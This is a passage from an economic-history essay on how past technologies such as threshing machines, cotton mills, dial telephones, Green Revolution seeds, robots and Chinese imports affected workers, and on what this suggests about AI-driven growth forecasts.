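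The effect also depended on what other ways labourers had to make a living. Machines had about a third as much effect on riots in parishes close to a manufacturing town, where people could leave for other work. The effect was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because the soil method works poorly in smaller samples.

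These results add to the evidence that slumps cause more conflict than booms do. The threshing machine raised productivity, but labourers rioted because they lost their winter income while the gain went to farmers and landowners.

### Why machine-breaking did not become revolution

Most machine-breakers wanted higher pay or the removal of a particular machine. The few who tried to overthrow the government failed. In June 1817, a few hundred men from around Pentrich in Derbyshire, some of them unemployed knitters, set out to march on Nottingham but scattered when they met a small party of cavalry.

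The British state was also in no danger of collapse. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that popular anger produces revolution only when war or bankruptcy has already crippled the government. Britain could still borrow, and its soldiers obeyed orders. In Paris in July 1830, by contrast, some troops joined the crowds, and the king fled. In England the army put down the Swing riots within months. Courts sentenced 252 people to death. The authorities executed 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

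Poor relief probably also helped limit unrest. The economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun found in *Social Organizations, Violence, and Modern Growth* (2013) that English counties with more generous relief had less unrest.

Even so, protest had political effects. In August 1819 about 60,000 people, many of them weavers, gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, when fewer than one in ten men could vote. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed at least 15 people in the Peterloo Massacre. Reform came soon after the Swing riots. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that areas close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class but not to farm labourers or most weavers, and two years later the new Parliament made poor relief harsher. The rioters did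 have some success, because farmers in parts of southern England did not bring back threshing machines on the old scale for many years.

The amount of unrest is a poor guide to how much people suffered. Hand spinners lost more jobs than any of the groups above but caused the government the least trouble. They were scattered across the country and worked alone or with their children, so they had little chance to organise.

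### Slavery and cotton

Enslaved people suffered far more from the cotton boom than British workers did. Britain imported about 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in 1791–95 and about 300 million in 1831–35. The American South supplied most of the increase, and its crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Owners and slave traders forced roughly a million of them to move to the new cotton lands, often separating families. Richard Steckel estimated in *A Dreadful Childhood* (1986) that about 35% of enslaved infants died before their first birthday, around twice the rate for the country as a whole.

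The amount of cotton that each person picked in a day more than tripled between 1805 and 1860. The historian Edward Baptist argues that this happened because planters set quotas, whipped people who missed them and then raised the quotas, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, which notes that critics accuse him of stretching the sources. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (2008), attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Their evidence, from the records of 142 plantations, is stronger than Baptist's about the cause, but it does not show that planters used less violence.

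### How far British industry depended on slavery

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped pay for British industry. He never claimed that slavery caused the Industrial Revolution, as *Slavery and Industrialization* (2020) points out, though people often credit him with that view. The size of the profits is in dispute. By conventional estimates, slave trading earned only about 0.5% of British GDP. Barbara Solow put the profits from owning slaves at around 5% of GDP, equal to about 80% of all domestic investment, though not all of that money went into industry.

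Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, tried to settle the question by comparing places within Britain. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it agreed to pay the owners £20 million, about 5% of GDP. The enslaved people received nothing, and many had to work unpaid for up to six more years. Heblich and colleagues used the owners' compensation claims, which record where each owner lived and how many people they owned, to map slave wealth across 849 areas of England and Wales.

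Richer places may have bought more slaves in the first place, so the researchers used the weather as a source of chance differences in slave wealth. Bad winds lengthened some Atlantic crossings, more of the captives died, and the traders lost money and often left the business. Areas whose slave-trading families had met worse winds had less slave wealth in 1833, fewer cotton mills and a smaller share of workers in manufacturing. Property values had not differed in this way before Britain entered the slave trade.

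The researchers then built a model of the economy and estimated that slave wealth had raised Britain's national income by 3.5%, about a decade's growth at the time, and local income by more than 40% in the places most involved in slavery. Owners of capital gained 11% and landowners lost slightly under 1%, while workers' expected welfare rose by about 3%.

A gain of 3.5% is large for a single source of wealth, but it is less than a tenth of the 44% rise in output per worker between 1770 and 1840 in Crafts's figures. The national estimate also depends on the model's assumption that slaveholders invested mostly near home. The study measures only wealth from Britain's own colonies, where sugar was the main crop, and leaves out any benefit from cheap American cotton. It supports the claim that slavery sped up British industrialisation and helped determine where it happened, but not the claim that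 industrialisation would have been impossible without slavery.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson similarly argue in *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution* (2023) that historians have underestimated slavery's role. *Imperial Measurement*, an essay from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, disputes even that claim.

The mills could not run without cotton, and enslaved people grew much of it. *Slavery and the new history of capitalism* argues that American cotton arrived too late to have caused the Industrial Revolution, which was well under way by the 1790s. Crop figures support this, since the whole American harvest of 1791 was less than a tenth of Britain's cotton imports. But much of the earlier cotton came from the Caribbean and Brazil, where enslaved people also grew it.

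Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that industry needed cheap cotton, which could have been grown without slavery. Eighteenth-century sugar plantations depended on forced labour, but a family could grow cotton efficiently on a small farm. Slaveholders took up cotton because they already owned slaves and their older crops were failing. After the Civil War ended slavery, white farmers in areas that planters had neglected began growing cotton, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool was back to its pre-war level. This is good evidence that the mills could have bought cheap cotton from free farmers, though many of the Black workers who still grew it were sharecroppers with few rights and heavy debts.

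If Wright is correct, industrialisation did not require slavery. But the mills still played a part in it, because British demand for cotton made slaveholding more profitable and slaveholders responded by extending it across the South. American law allowed this, which makes it one of the clearest cases of avoidable harm.

### India's spinners and weavers

India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth in the early eighteenth century. By the middle of the nineteenth, it had lost its whole export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain, according to *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008). A history textbook from NCERT, the Indian government's schoolbook body, reports that cotton cloth fell from 33% of India's exports in 1811–12 to 3% in 1850–51. Part of that fall in share came from growth in other exports, but even if India's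 total exports had tripled, the value of its cloth exports would have fallen by nearly three quarters.

British machines were only part of the reason Indian cloth-making declined. Clingingsmith and Williamson date the decline from about 1750, before the mills existed. They attribute the early part largely to the break-up of the Mughal empire and to more frequent droughts, which raised food prices and therefore the wages cloth-makers had to pay. After about 1810, cheap factory goods caused most of the decline. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that Indian GDP per head fell from over 60% of the British level in 1600 to under 15% in 1871. Indian incomes had been falling for two centuries before 1800 and then levelled off, so the gap widened in the nineteenth century mainly because Britain grew. Even so, the paper finds that India's industrial output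 shrank slightly in the first three decades of that century.

Colonial rule made the losses worse. In 1813 Britain charged duties of well over 50% on Indian cotton cloth, while British cloth entered India almost free of duty. The United States and several German states protected their young textile industries with tariffs, but Indians had no government of their own that could do the same.

As in Britain, spinners and weavers fared differently. Imported yarn destroyed the work of hand spinners, again mostly women, but gave weavers a cheaper material. Some historians, including Tirthankar Roy, argue that this helped many handloom weavers stay in business. Handlooms still made about a quarter of India's cloth in the 1930s. The number of jobs lost remains uncertain because India had no national census before the 1870s. In *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, Nagar (2026) estimates employment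 in each craft from 1800 to 1940 by dividing the amount of cotton and yarn the industry used by the amount one worker could plausibly process. A small error in the assumed amount per worker can change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of workers.

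## Why some transitions shared their gains more widely

Cheap factory yarn ruined India's hand spinners but helped many of its weavers. Because of cases like this, many economists think that who gains from a technology depends less on how much it adds to output than on the conditions in which it arrives. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the best-known version of this argument in *Power and Progress*, which rejects the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that rising productivity automatically makes most people better off. According to the summary in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), they set two conditions for broad prosperity. The technology must raise workers' marginal productivity, which is what one extra worker adds to output, and workers must have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

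Output per worker can rise while the value of an extra worker falls. Suppose ten people in a warehouse each pack 100 boxes a day, and an eleventh would pack another 100. The owner then buys a machine that packs 2,000 boxes a day and needs one person to watch it. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 2,000, but a second person would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one.

Bargaining power matters most where employers face little competition for staff. If a worker adds $200 a day and several firms want to hire, pay should rise towards $200 even without a union. If the only mill in the valley pays that worker $120, its owner keeps the other $80. A union, a minimum wage or a cheap train to the next town could each raise the worker's pay. Britain's handloom weavers lacked both competition for their labour and union protection after 1800, since power looms were taking over their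 work and the law banned unions until 1824.

The claim that workers need power to share in the gains can easily become circular, because one can always infer whether they had power from whether they gained. A fair test has to measure power separately from wages, for example by whether unions were legal or whether other employers were hiring nearby.

### Displacement and new tasks

According to MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, a technology raises wages only when it creates new tasks for workers or new demand in related industries. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this idea into a model in which people do some of the tasks in production and machines do the others.

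Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each taking 1% of all spending, and people do 60 of them. If output is 100, wages total 60. Firms then automate ten of the tasks people do, and output rises by 5%. People now do 50 tasks, so wages fall to half of 105, or 52.5. Later, firms replace eight outdated machine tasks with eight new ones that only people can do, which raises wages to 58% of output.

| | Tasks that people do | Output | Total wages |
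|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 of 100 | 100 | 60.0 |
| After firms automate ten tasks | 50 of 100 | 105 | 52.5 |
| After firms add eight new tasks for people | 58 of 100 | 105 | 60.9 |

In this example, automation alone cuts total wages by 12.5% even though output grows. Without new tasks, output would have to rise by 20% to make up for this. A technology that replaces many workers but saves little money is therefore worse for them than one that replaces the same number and makes goods far cheaper. New tasks can restore total wages without restoring the pay of the people who lost the old ones, since firms may hire others to do the new work.

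### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The telephone company AT&T was then the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about 4% of the country's young, white, American-born working women. Over the next twenty years AT&T replaced most of its local operators with machines that callers controlled by turning a dial. The switch in each city usually took a few minutes and followed two or three years of preparation.

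In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to date when US cities switched from manual to mechanical telephone exchanges. They compared 261 smaller cities that switched before 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

Two economists traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next to find out what happened to those already in the job. Because women changed their names when they married, the economists used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood.

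Ten years later, people who had been operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had jobs a year later, but many had been out of work for a time or were earning less than before.

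Young women who reached working age after a switch did much better. Their employment rate, about 40%, hardly changed. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share rose by 0.5 points for typists and secretaries and by 0.8 points for restaurant workers. The typical pay of their occupations fell by about 1%, and by about 2% for those aged 16 to 20, who more often went into restaurant work.

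The best estimate is that other jobs replaced all the lost operator jobs, but the data cannot quite rule out that they replaced none. The lost jobs were equal to about 0.7% of the number of young women in these cities, working or not. The 95% range for the change in these women's employment rate runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9. The wage data are weaker still, and a change of up to 10% in either direction would not show up in them.

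Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for the young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. Doctors, for example, began hiring stenographers to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone calls did not create the jobs, because AT&T usually raised its prices when a city switched. The explanation rests partly on ruling out others, but the pattern of new employers is hard to explain otherwise.

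Young women's employment did not recover everywhere. It fell after a switch in the places where the Great Depression was most severe, and cities that depended on manufacturing, which hired mostly men, also did worse. New work appeared only where employers had money to spend and were willing to hire women.

This case fits the new-tasks explanation well but the worker-power explanation badly. Company-run unions had replaced the operators' independent ones in the early 1920s, so later cohorts owed little to organised bargaining. Those cohorts benefited from growing demand for office staff and from free high schools. Women born in 1890 averaged just over eight years of school, and those born in 1925 averaged nearly eleven. Feigenbaum and Gross treat schooling as background and do not estimate how much it helped. The good result also covers only the women AT&T would have hired. The company employed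 no Black operators until after 1940, and Black women had far fewer other jobs open to them.

### The Green Revolution

In the 1960s plant breeders produced new varieties of wheat and rice with short, stiff stems. Older varieties grew tall and fell over when farmers used a lot of fertiliser, while the new ones could carry much more grain. Farmers in developing countries began to receive them in 1965, and the large harvests that followed became known as the Green Revolution. By 1977–78 the new wheat covered about two thirds of the wheat land in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal.

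In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimated how improved crop varieties affected 90 developing countries. They first compared crops within the same country and year to see how much faster yields grew once breeders had released an improved variety. They then used the crops each country grew before 1965 to predict its gains, and checked whether countries with larger predicted gains had faster economic growth.

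The new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If they had arrived ten years later, income per head in developing countries would have been 17% ($1,273) lower in 2010, and the total loss by then would have been about $83 trillion. Birth rates fell as incomes rose, so the delay would also have left these countries with 223 million more people. After the first farmers settled down, by contrast, population growth absorbed most of the extra food.

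The effect on yields is more certain than the effect on income, because crops that breeders had not yet improved provide a good comparison. The income estimate assumes that countries growing rice and wheat had no other advantage, but several Asian rice growers also built up export industries in these decades. Gollin and colleagues reply that international research centres determined when the new seeds became available, and that the centres' funders acted out of worry about famine and rural revolution, and did not choose countries because their economies were likely to grow.

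The gains also reached poor families' children. Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, studied 600,000 births and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of modern seeds was associated with 13 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births. The reduction was larger for boys and in poorer households. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, which summarizes this research, reports that the new seeds cut infant deaths by an average of 24 to 53 per 1,000 births across 37 countries between 1961 and 2000.

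Farmers did not need bargaining power to get these gains, because nobody owned the technology. Governments and charitable foundations had paid for the research, the centres gave the seeds away, and farmers could save part of a harvest to plant or share with neighbours. In irrigated districts the varieties also raised demand for labour, because there was more grain to harvest and fast-growing rice left time for a second crop.

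Many people missed out because improved varieties of their crops came late. Growers of barley, sorghum and millet got few before the 1980s, and growers of cassava and other root crops mostly waited longer. These crops fed much of sub-Saharan Africa. Breeders had less earlier research to build on, because research stations in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades but had done very little on cassava. When improved varieties of sorghum and cassava did arrive, they raised yields only modestly.

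The Green Revolution may have left some farmers worse off. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin reported in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution* (2003) that falling food prices helped consumers, but that farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than the price of their crops. A farmer in a dry district whose harvest stayed the same earned less, because larger harvests elsewhere had lowered the price. Heavier use of fertiliser also did harm. Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon (2014) found that Indian babies conceived when the water contained more fertiliser were more likely to die in infancy.

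### Industrial robots

Robots that weld, paint and lift have spread through American factories since the 1990s, most of all in the car industry. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) measures their effects by comparing 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. A car-making area might buy robots because its firms were already in trouble, so losses with other causes could look like effects of the robots. The paper therefore predicts each area's robot adoption from its mix of industries in earlier decades and from how quickly the same industries were adopting robots in Europe.

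Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that adding one robot per 1,000 workers in an area lowered the share of people in work there by about 0.4 percentage points and wages by about 0.8%, relative to other areas. Some of the benefit, such as cheaper cars, reached people everywhere, and after allowing for that they put the national effect at about 0.2 points of employment and 0.4% of wages. The United States added roughly one robot per 1,000 workers over the period they studied, so the national loss came to around 400,000 jobs. That is small in a workforce of some 150 million, but the losses were concentrated in a few industrial areas, many around the Great Lakes.

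The local estimates compare places with each other, so they cannot by themselves show how many jobs the whole country lost. The national figures depend on a model of trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local ones.

Robots also affected people's health. Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani used a similar method in *Death by Robots?* (2022) and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers in an area led to about 8 extra deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about 4 per 100,000 women of that age. Drug overdoses and suicides were among the causes. However, Rania Gihleb and colleagues found in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (2022) that workplace injuries fell where firms used more robots.

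Germany used far more robots per worker than the United States, but Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs there made up for all the factory jobs that robots replaced. Existing factory workers were more likely to stay with their employers, often in new tasks. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who took fewer factory jobs and more often went to university. Gihleb and colleagues also found no harm to mental health from robots in Germany.

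German law gives employees a say in how a firm makes changes, through elected works councils, and apprenticeships give workers skills they can use in new tasks. Either could explain the difference, as could strong foreign demand for German cars and machinery in the same years, which gave employers a reason to keep trained staff. The comparison shows that robots need not reduce employment, but it does not show what protected German workers.

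### The China trade shock

Imports can affect a factory worker in the same way as a machine, by letting customers get the same goods more cheaply without that worker. Chinese exports grew very quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed American areas and individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to see how both recovered from the competition. To separate the effects of China's rise from those of problems in American industry, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

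Their figures compare an average area with one that had one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese competition, which put it roughly on the edge of the most exposed sixth. By 2010, the more exposed area had lost additional factory jobs equal to 0.8% of its working-age population in 2000, and by 2019 the loss had grown to 1.4%. Factories had employed 10.6% of that population, so the 2019 loss was about 13% of factory jobs. More than 90% of the losses came in a few industries, such as clothing, furniture and electronics.

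Growth in other jobs offset only about 60% of the loss in the first decade. Their number then rose so quickly that by 2019 the exposed areas had a net gain in jobs equal to 2.1% of their original working-age population. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops and restaurants. Many paid less than factory work.

As these places recovered, most of the new jobs went to immigrants and to young people who had been children in 2000, rather than to former factory workers. Women and college graduates got a disproportionate share. Because the population had also grown, the share of adults in work was still about a percentage point lower in 2019 than it would otherwise have been.

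Autor and colleagues also traced the people who had worked in factories in 2000. By 2019, for every 1,000 of them still of working age, the extra competition had left about 12 fewer in local factories and 16 fewer in jobs in other areas, but 25 more in local jobs outside manufacturing. Overall, about three fewer were in work, compared with about ten fewer in 2010. Employment had recovered fairly well, but pay had not. Workers who had started in the lower two thirds of earners were less likely to rise into the top third, while the highest earners had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere.

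Fewer of these workers moved away, which is surprising because people usually leave places where work is scarce. Autor and colleagues suggest that falling house prices may have made it cheaper to stay. They also suggest that as former factory workers retired, Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programmes for older people, kept money flowing into these areas and paid for many of the new health jobs. They present both ideas as questions for further research.

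The figures compare exposed areas and workers with others, so they leave out gains that everyone shared, such as cheaper goods. They also leave out harm beyond the job market. Autor and colleagues cite studies of the years up to 2007 that found more child poverty, more deaths linked to risky behaviour and less money for public services in exposed areas.

### Speed, place, new work and public support

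| | Dial telephones | Green Revolution | American robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes in each city, about 60 years nationally | About 12 years to cover two thirds of South Asia's wheat land | Steady growth from the early 1990s | Fastest from 2000 to 2007 |
| Where the losses fell | Thinly across many cities | On some farmers outside the irrigated wheat and rice districts | On car-making and other industrial areas | On towns making goods such as clothing and furniture |
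| New work nearby | Offices and restaurants, quickly | More farm work where harvests grew | Too little to replace the lost jobs | Health, schools and shops, after about ten years |
| Public support | Free high schools, but no unemployment pay until the late 1930s | Public research and free seeds | Temporary unemployment pay | Temporary unemployment pay, and pensions and health care in old age |

Speed alone does not explain who suffered. A city's switch to dial telephones was as fast as any change in the table, yet the next cohort of young women was hardly worse off. Slow change does help workers already in a trade, because much of the decline in jobs can come through retirement, as it did when American farms shed most of their workers. Telephone operators did not have that time, and many of them ended up worse off.

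How concentrated the job losses are seems to matter more. When a city switched to automatic telephone dialing, about 2% of young women's jobs there disappeared, and other local employers could take on that many people. A town that depended on furniture making lost a much larger part of its economy to Chinese imports, including customers for its shops and tax money for its schools. Older telephone operators were also more likely to move away after a switch, while factory workers hit by Chinese imports became less likely to move.

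In both American cases where economists followed individual workers, most of the new jobs went to people who had never done the old ones. An official who looks only at total employment in a growing town would therefore miss the losses of its older workers and think the harm had ended.

The four cases differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The new seeds, for example, were free, spread across whole regions and raised demand for farm labour, and any of these could explain much of their success. Studies that compare similar workers under different rules give better evidence on public support.

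### Do good institutions come first?

Institutions such as unions, schools and unemployment insurance shape how people share gains and losses. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, tracked workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in seven European countries. Workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much of their earnings as workers in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer found another job. Denmark and Sweden spend heavily on retraining and job placement, but they also already had lower unemployment, so policy may explain only part of the gap.

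The United States government offers retraining and longer unemployment pay to workers who lose their jobs to imports. Some of the officials who decide which groups of workers qualify approve more applications than others, so similar workers can get different answers by luck. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman used these differences to estimate that workers who got the help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly advantage had faded by the end of the decade.

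There is also good evidence that bargaining power affects how people divide the gains. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Henry Farber and colleagues used opinion surveys going back to 1936 and found that American unions raised their members' pay and drew in many less-educated workers in the middle of the century. They attribute a significant part of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s to unions. They also looked at states where new laws and wartime orders had helped unions recruit, which makes it less likely that prosperity caused both the higher pay and the growth in membership.

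A serious objection is that good institutions may result from growth. A rich country can afford pensions and sewers, and its citizens have the education and time to demand them. Treisman's finding that rising incomes eventually make governments more democratic supports this objection. So does the fact that British wages began to catch up with output in the 1840s, decades before most workers could vote.

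The best-known dispute is about whether institutions make countries rich. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and James Robinson argued that they do, using the death rates of early European settlers. Where disease killed many settlers, colonisers tended to set up governments that extracted wealth rather than protecting property, and these places are poorer today. Edward Glaeser and colleagues replied in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that settlers also brought education, and that many poor countries grew under dictators and improved their institutions afterwards. South Korea, for example, became a democracy only after more than two decades of fast growth. David Albouy (2012) added that the original study borrowed death rates from other places for more than half of its countries.

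Even if Glaeser and colleagues are right about growth, their objection applies less well to how countries share the gains. The Green Revolution helped poor families under many weak and undemocratic governments, because foreign donors paid for the research and the seeds spread from farmer to farmer. One good institution, free public research, did much of what people might have expected a strong state to do.

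Wealth alone does not produce support for displaced workers. The United States was much richer in 2000 than in 1920, but workers who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports still struggled to find comparable work, as displaced telephone operators had decades earlier. The United States was also richer than Denmark, yet it spent a far smaller share of its income on retraining unemployed people and helping them find work.

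## What the history implies for trillion-dollar gains from AI

Governments have usually had decades to catch up with a new technology, as British towns did before they built sewers. How long they will have with AI depends on how much it adds to output and how quickly, and forecasts differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Turning the forecasts into yearly growth

In September 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could add $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030, about 16% of world output, or 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. No such acceleration is visible yet. The IMF puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, no faster than in the 2010s (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). There have been a pandemic and several wars since the estimate, so nobody can say how fast the world would have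 grown without AI.

Later estimates vary much more. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, lists estimated output gains from about 1% to 45%. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the lowest, and the one from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model is close to it. Goldman Sachs's estimate is in the middle. The highest comes from a Bank for International Settlements paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, which assumes that AI will affect every industry at least somewhat.

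*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), the newest major forecast, describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme future for the United States up to 2030. Its publisher, Anthropic, makes the Claude AI models and has an obvious interest in the subject. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one.

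Comparing these figures requires converting each total to a yearly rate. Goldman's 7% over ten years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, because the tenth root of 1.07 is about 1.007. The table treats the gains in the Anthropic scenarios as arriving over four years.

| Forecast | Economy | Total gain in output | Extra growth per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | United States | 0.9–1.6% in 10 years | 0.1–0.2 |
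| Penn Wharton (2025) | United States | 1.5% in 10 years | 0.15 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | United States | 1.6% by 2030 | 0.4 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | World | 7% in 10 years | 0.7 |
| McKinsey (2018) | World | 16% by 2030 | 1.2 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | United States | 20–45% in 10 years | 1.8–3.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | United States | 8.3% by 2030 | 2.0 |
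| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | United States | 32% by 2030 | 7.2 |

In 2026 dollars, the modest, substantial and extreme Anthropic scenarios add about $0.5 trillion, $2.7 trillion and $10 trillion a year to American output. A gain of $1 trillion a year therefore falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point in the modest scenario, to 4.6% in the substantial one and to nearly 12% in the extreme one.

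Headlines often present a model's extreme case as its forecast, as The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) does. A $30 trillion economy growing 2% a year would reach about $33 trillion in five years, and adding 32% gives $44 trillion. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who cited the number at the IMF meetings in Bangkok, conceded that it sounded "very outlandish".

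Standard estimates put growth in British output per worker at about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800 and about 1.1% a year at its fastest, between 1830 and 1860. On Acemoglu's figures, AI would add less each year than Britain gained in the slower period. On McKinsey's, AI alone would add about as much as Britain gained from all sources in the faster period, and on the highest estimates it would add several times as much.

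The comparison is less alarming than it seems, because the British figures measure total growth, while the AI forecasts are for growth beyond what would have happened anyway. The United States is already growing by 2.3% a year with a workforce that has stopped expanding, so its output per worker is rising about twice as fast as Britain's ever did in that century. That rate is now ordinary, and Americans mostly don't experience it as upheaval.

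The White House report argues that the lowest forecasts already look wrong because AI investment added 1.3% to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. That confuses a building boom with a lasting gain in productivity. The 1.3% also seems high for the full year. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates a contribution of 0.4 points for all of 2025 and expects about the same in 2026.

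### Why forecasters disagree

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the disagreement over AI's economic effects to three questions. The first is which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, from hard ones such as treating a patient or teaching a class, and expects AI to help little with the hard ones. Anton Korinek, an economist who now works at Anthropic, thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI keeps managing harder tasks. The second question is whether hospitals, courts and licensing boards will let firms use what AI can do. The third is whether AI can produce new ideas as well as goods. If it can, growth might keep accelerating instead of rising once and settling back.

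The essay understates the gap between the two economists' estimates. It gives a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and the 18% in one of Korinek's scenarios, but the 0.71% is a ten-year total and the 18% is for a single year, so the yearly rates differ about 250-fold.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether most of the disagreement is about how good AI will get. It surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with proven records and the general public. The typical respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with the usual forecast of 2.0%. It then asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI beating humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, economists still forecast growth of only 3.5%.

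Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about what capable AI would do to the economy, more than how soon it would arrive. Even clear evidence that AI can do a job would therefore not settle the argument, because many economists expect slow adoption and persistent bottlenecks to hold back growth.

### Slow spread or sudden change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Methods can improve in months, but firms, laws and working habits change more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity. They note that 40%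 of American adults said they used generative AI in 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, made the opposing case in a statement they signed in July 2026. It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could cause changes larger than the Industrial Revolution. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, and Korinek was one of the statement's four organisers.

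In the figures Crafts used, British output per worker rose by 64% between 1770 and 1860. Matching that rise within ten years would take growth of about 5% a year. If American productivity would otherwise grow by 2% a year, AI would have to add about 3 percentage points. Only the upper end of Aldasoro and colleagues' range and the extreme Anthropic scenario are that high. The signatories say only that such a change "could" happen. The evidence allows for that, but most published forecasts are much lower.

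Evidence on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. Individuals took it up faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. Firms have been slower. AI Frontiers reported in May that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had put AI to use, according to US Census Bureau data. Electricity followed a similar path. Many factories had electric motors long before their owners rebuilt the factories around them. Unlike electricity, AI could speed up its own adoption by doing some of the software work and paperwork involved.

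The statement also asks governments to steer AI towards helping people do their work. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. He has a point about steam, since the British measures that did the most good, such as sewers and schools, dealt with the effects of industry rather than engine design. But steering did work in the Green Revolution, when governments and foundations chose the crops that breeders worked on.

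### Korinek and Autor on the future of work

*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) argues that AI could reverse the change that made workers well paid. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and population grew to use up whatever it could produce, so wages stayed low. Industrialisation made machines plentiful and labour scarce, because every new factory needed workers, and wages in rich countries have since risen about twentyfold. If software and robots could do everything people do, firms could build more of them instead of hiring people. Labour would stop being scarce, and the income would go to whoever owned the machines, land and energy.

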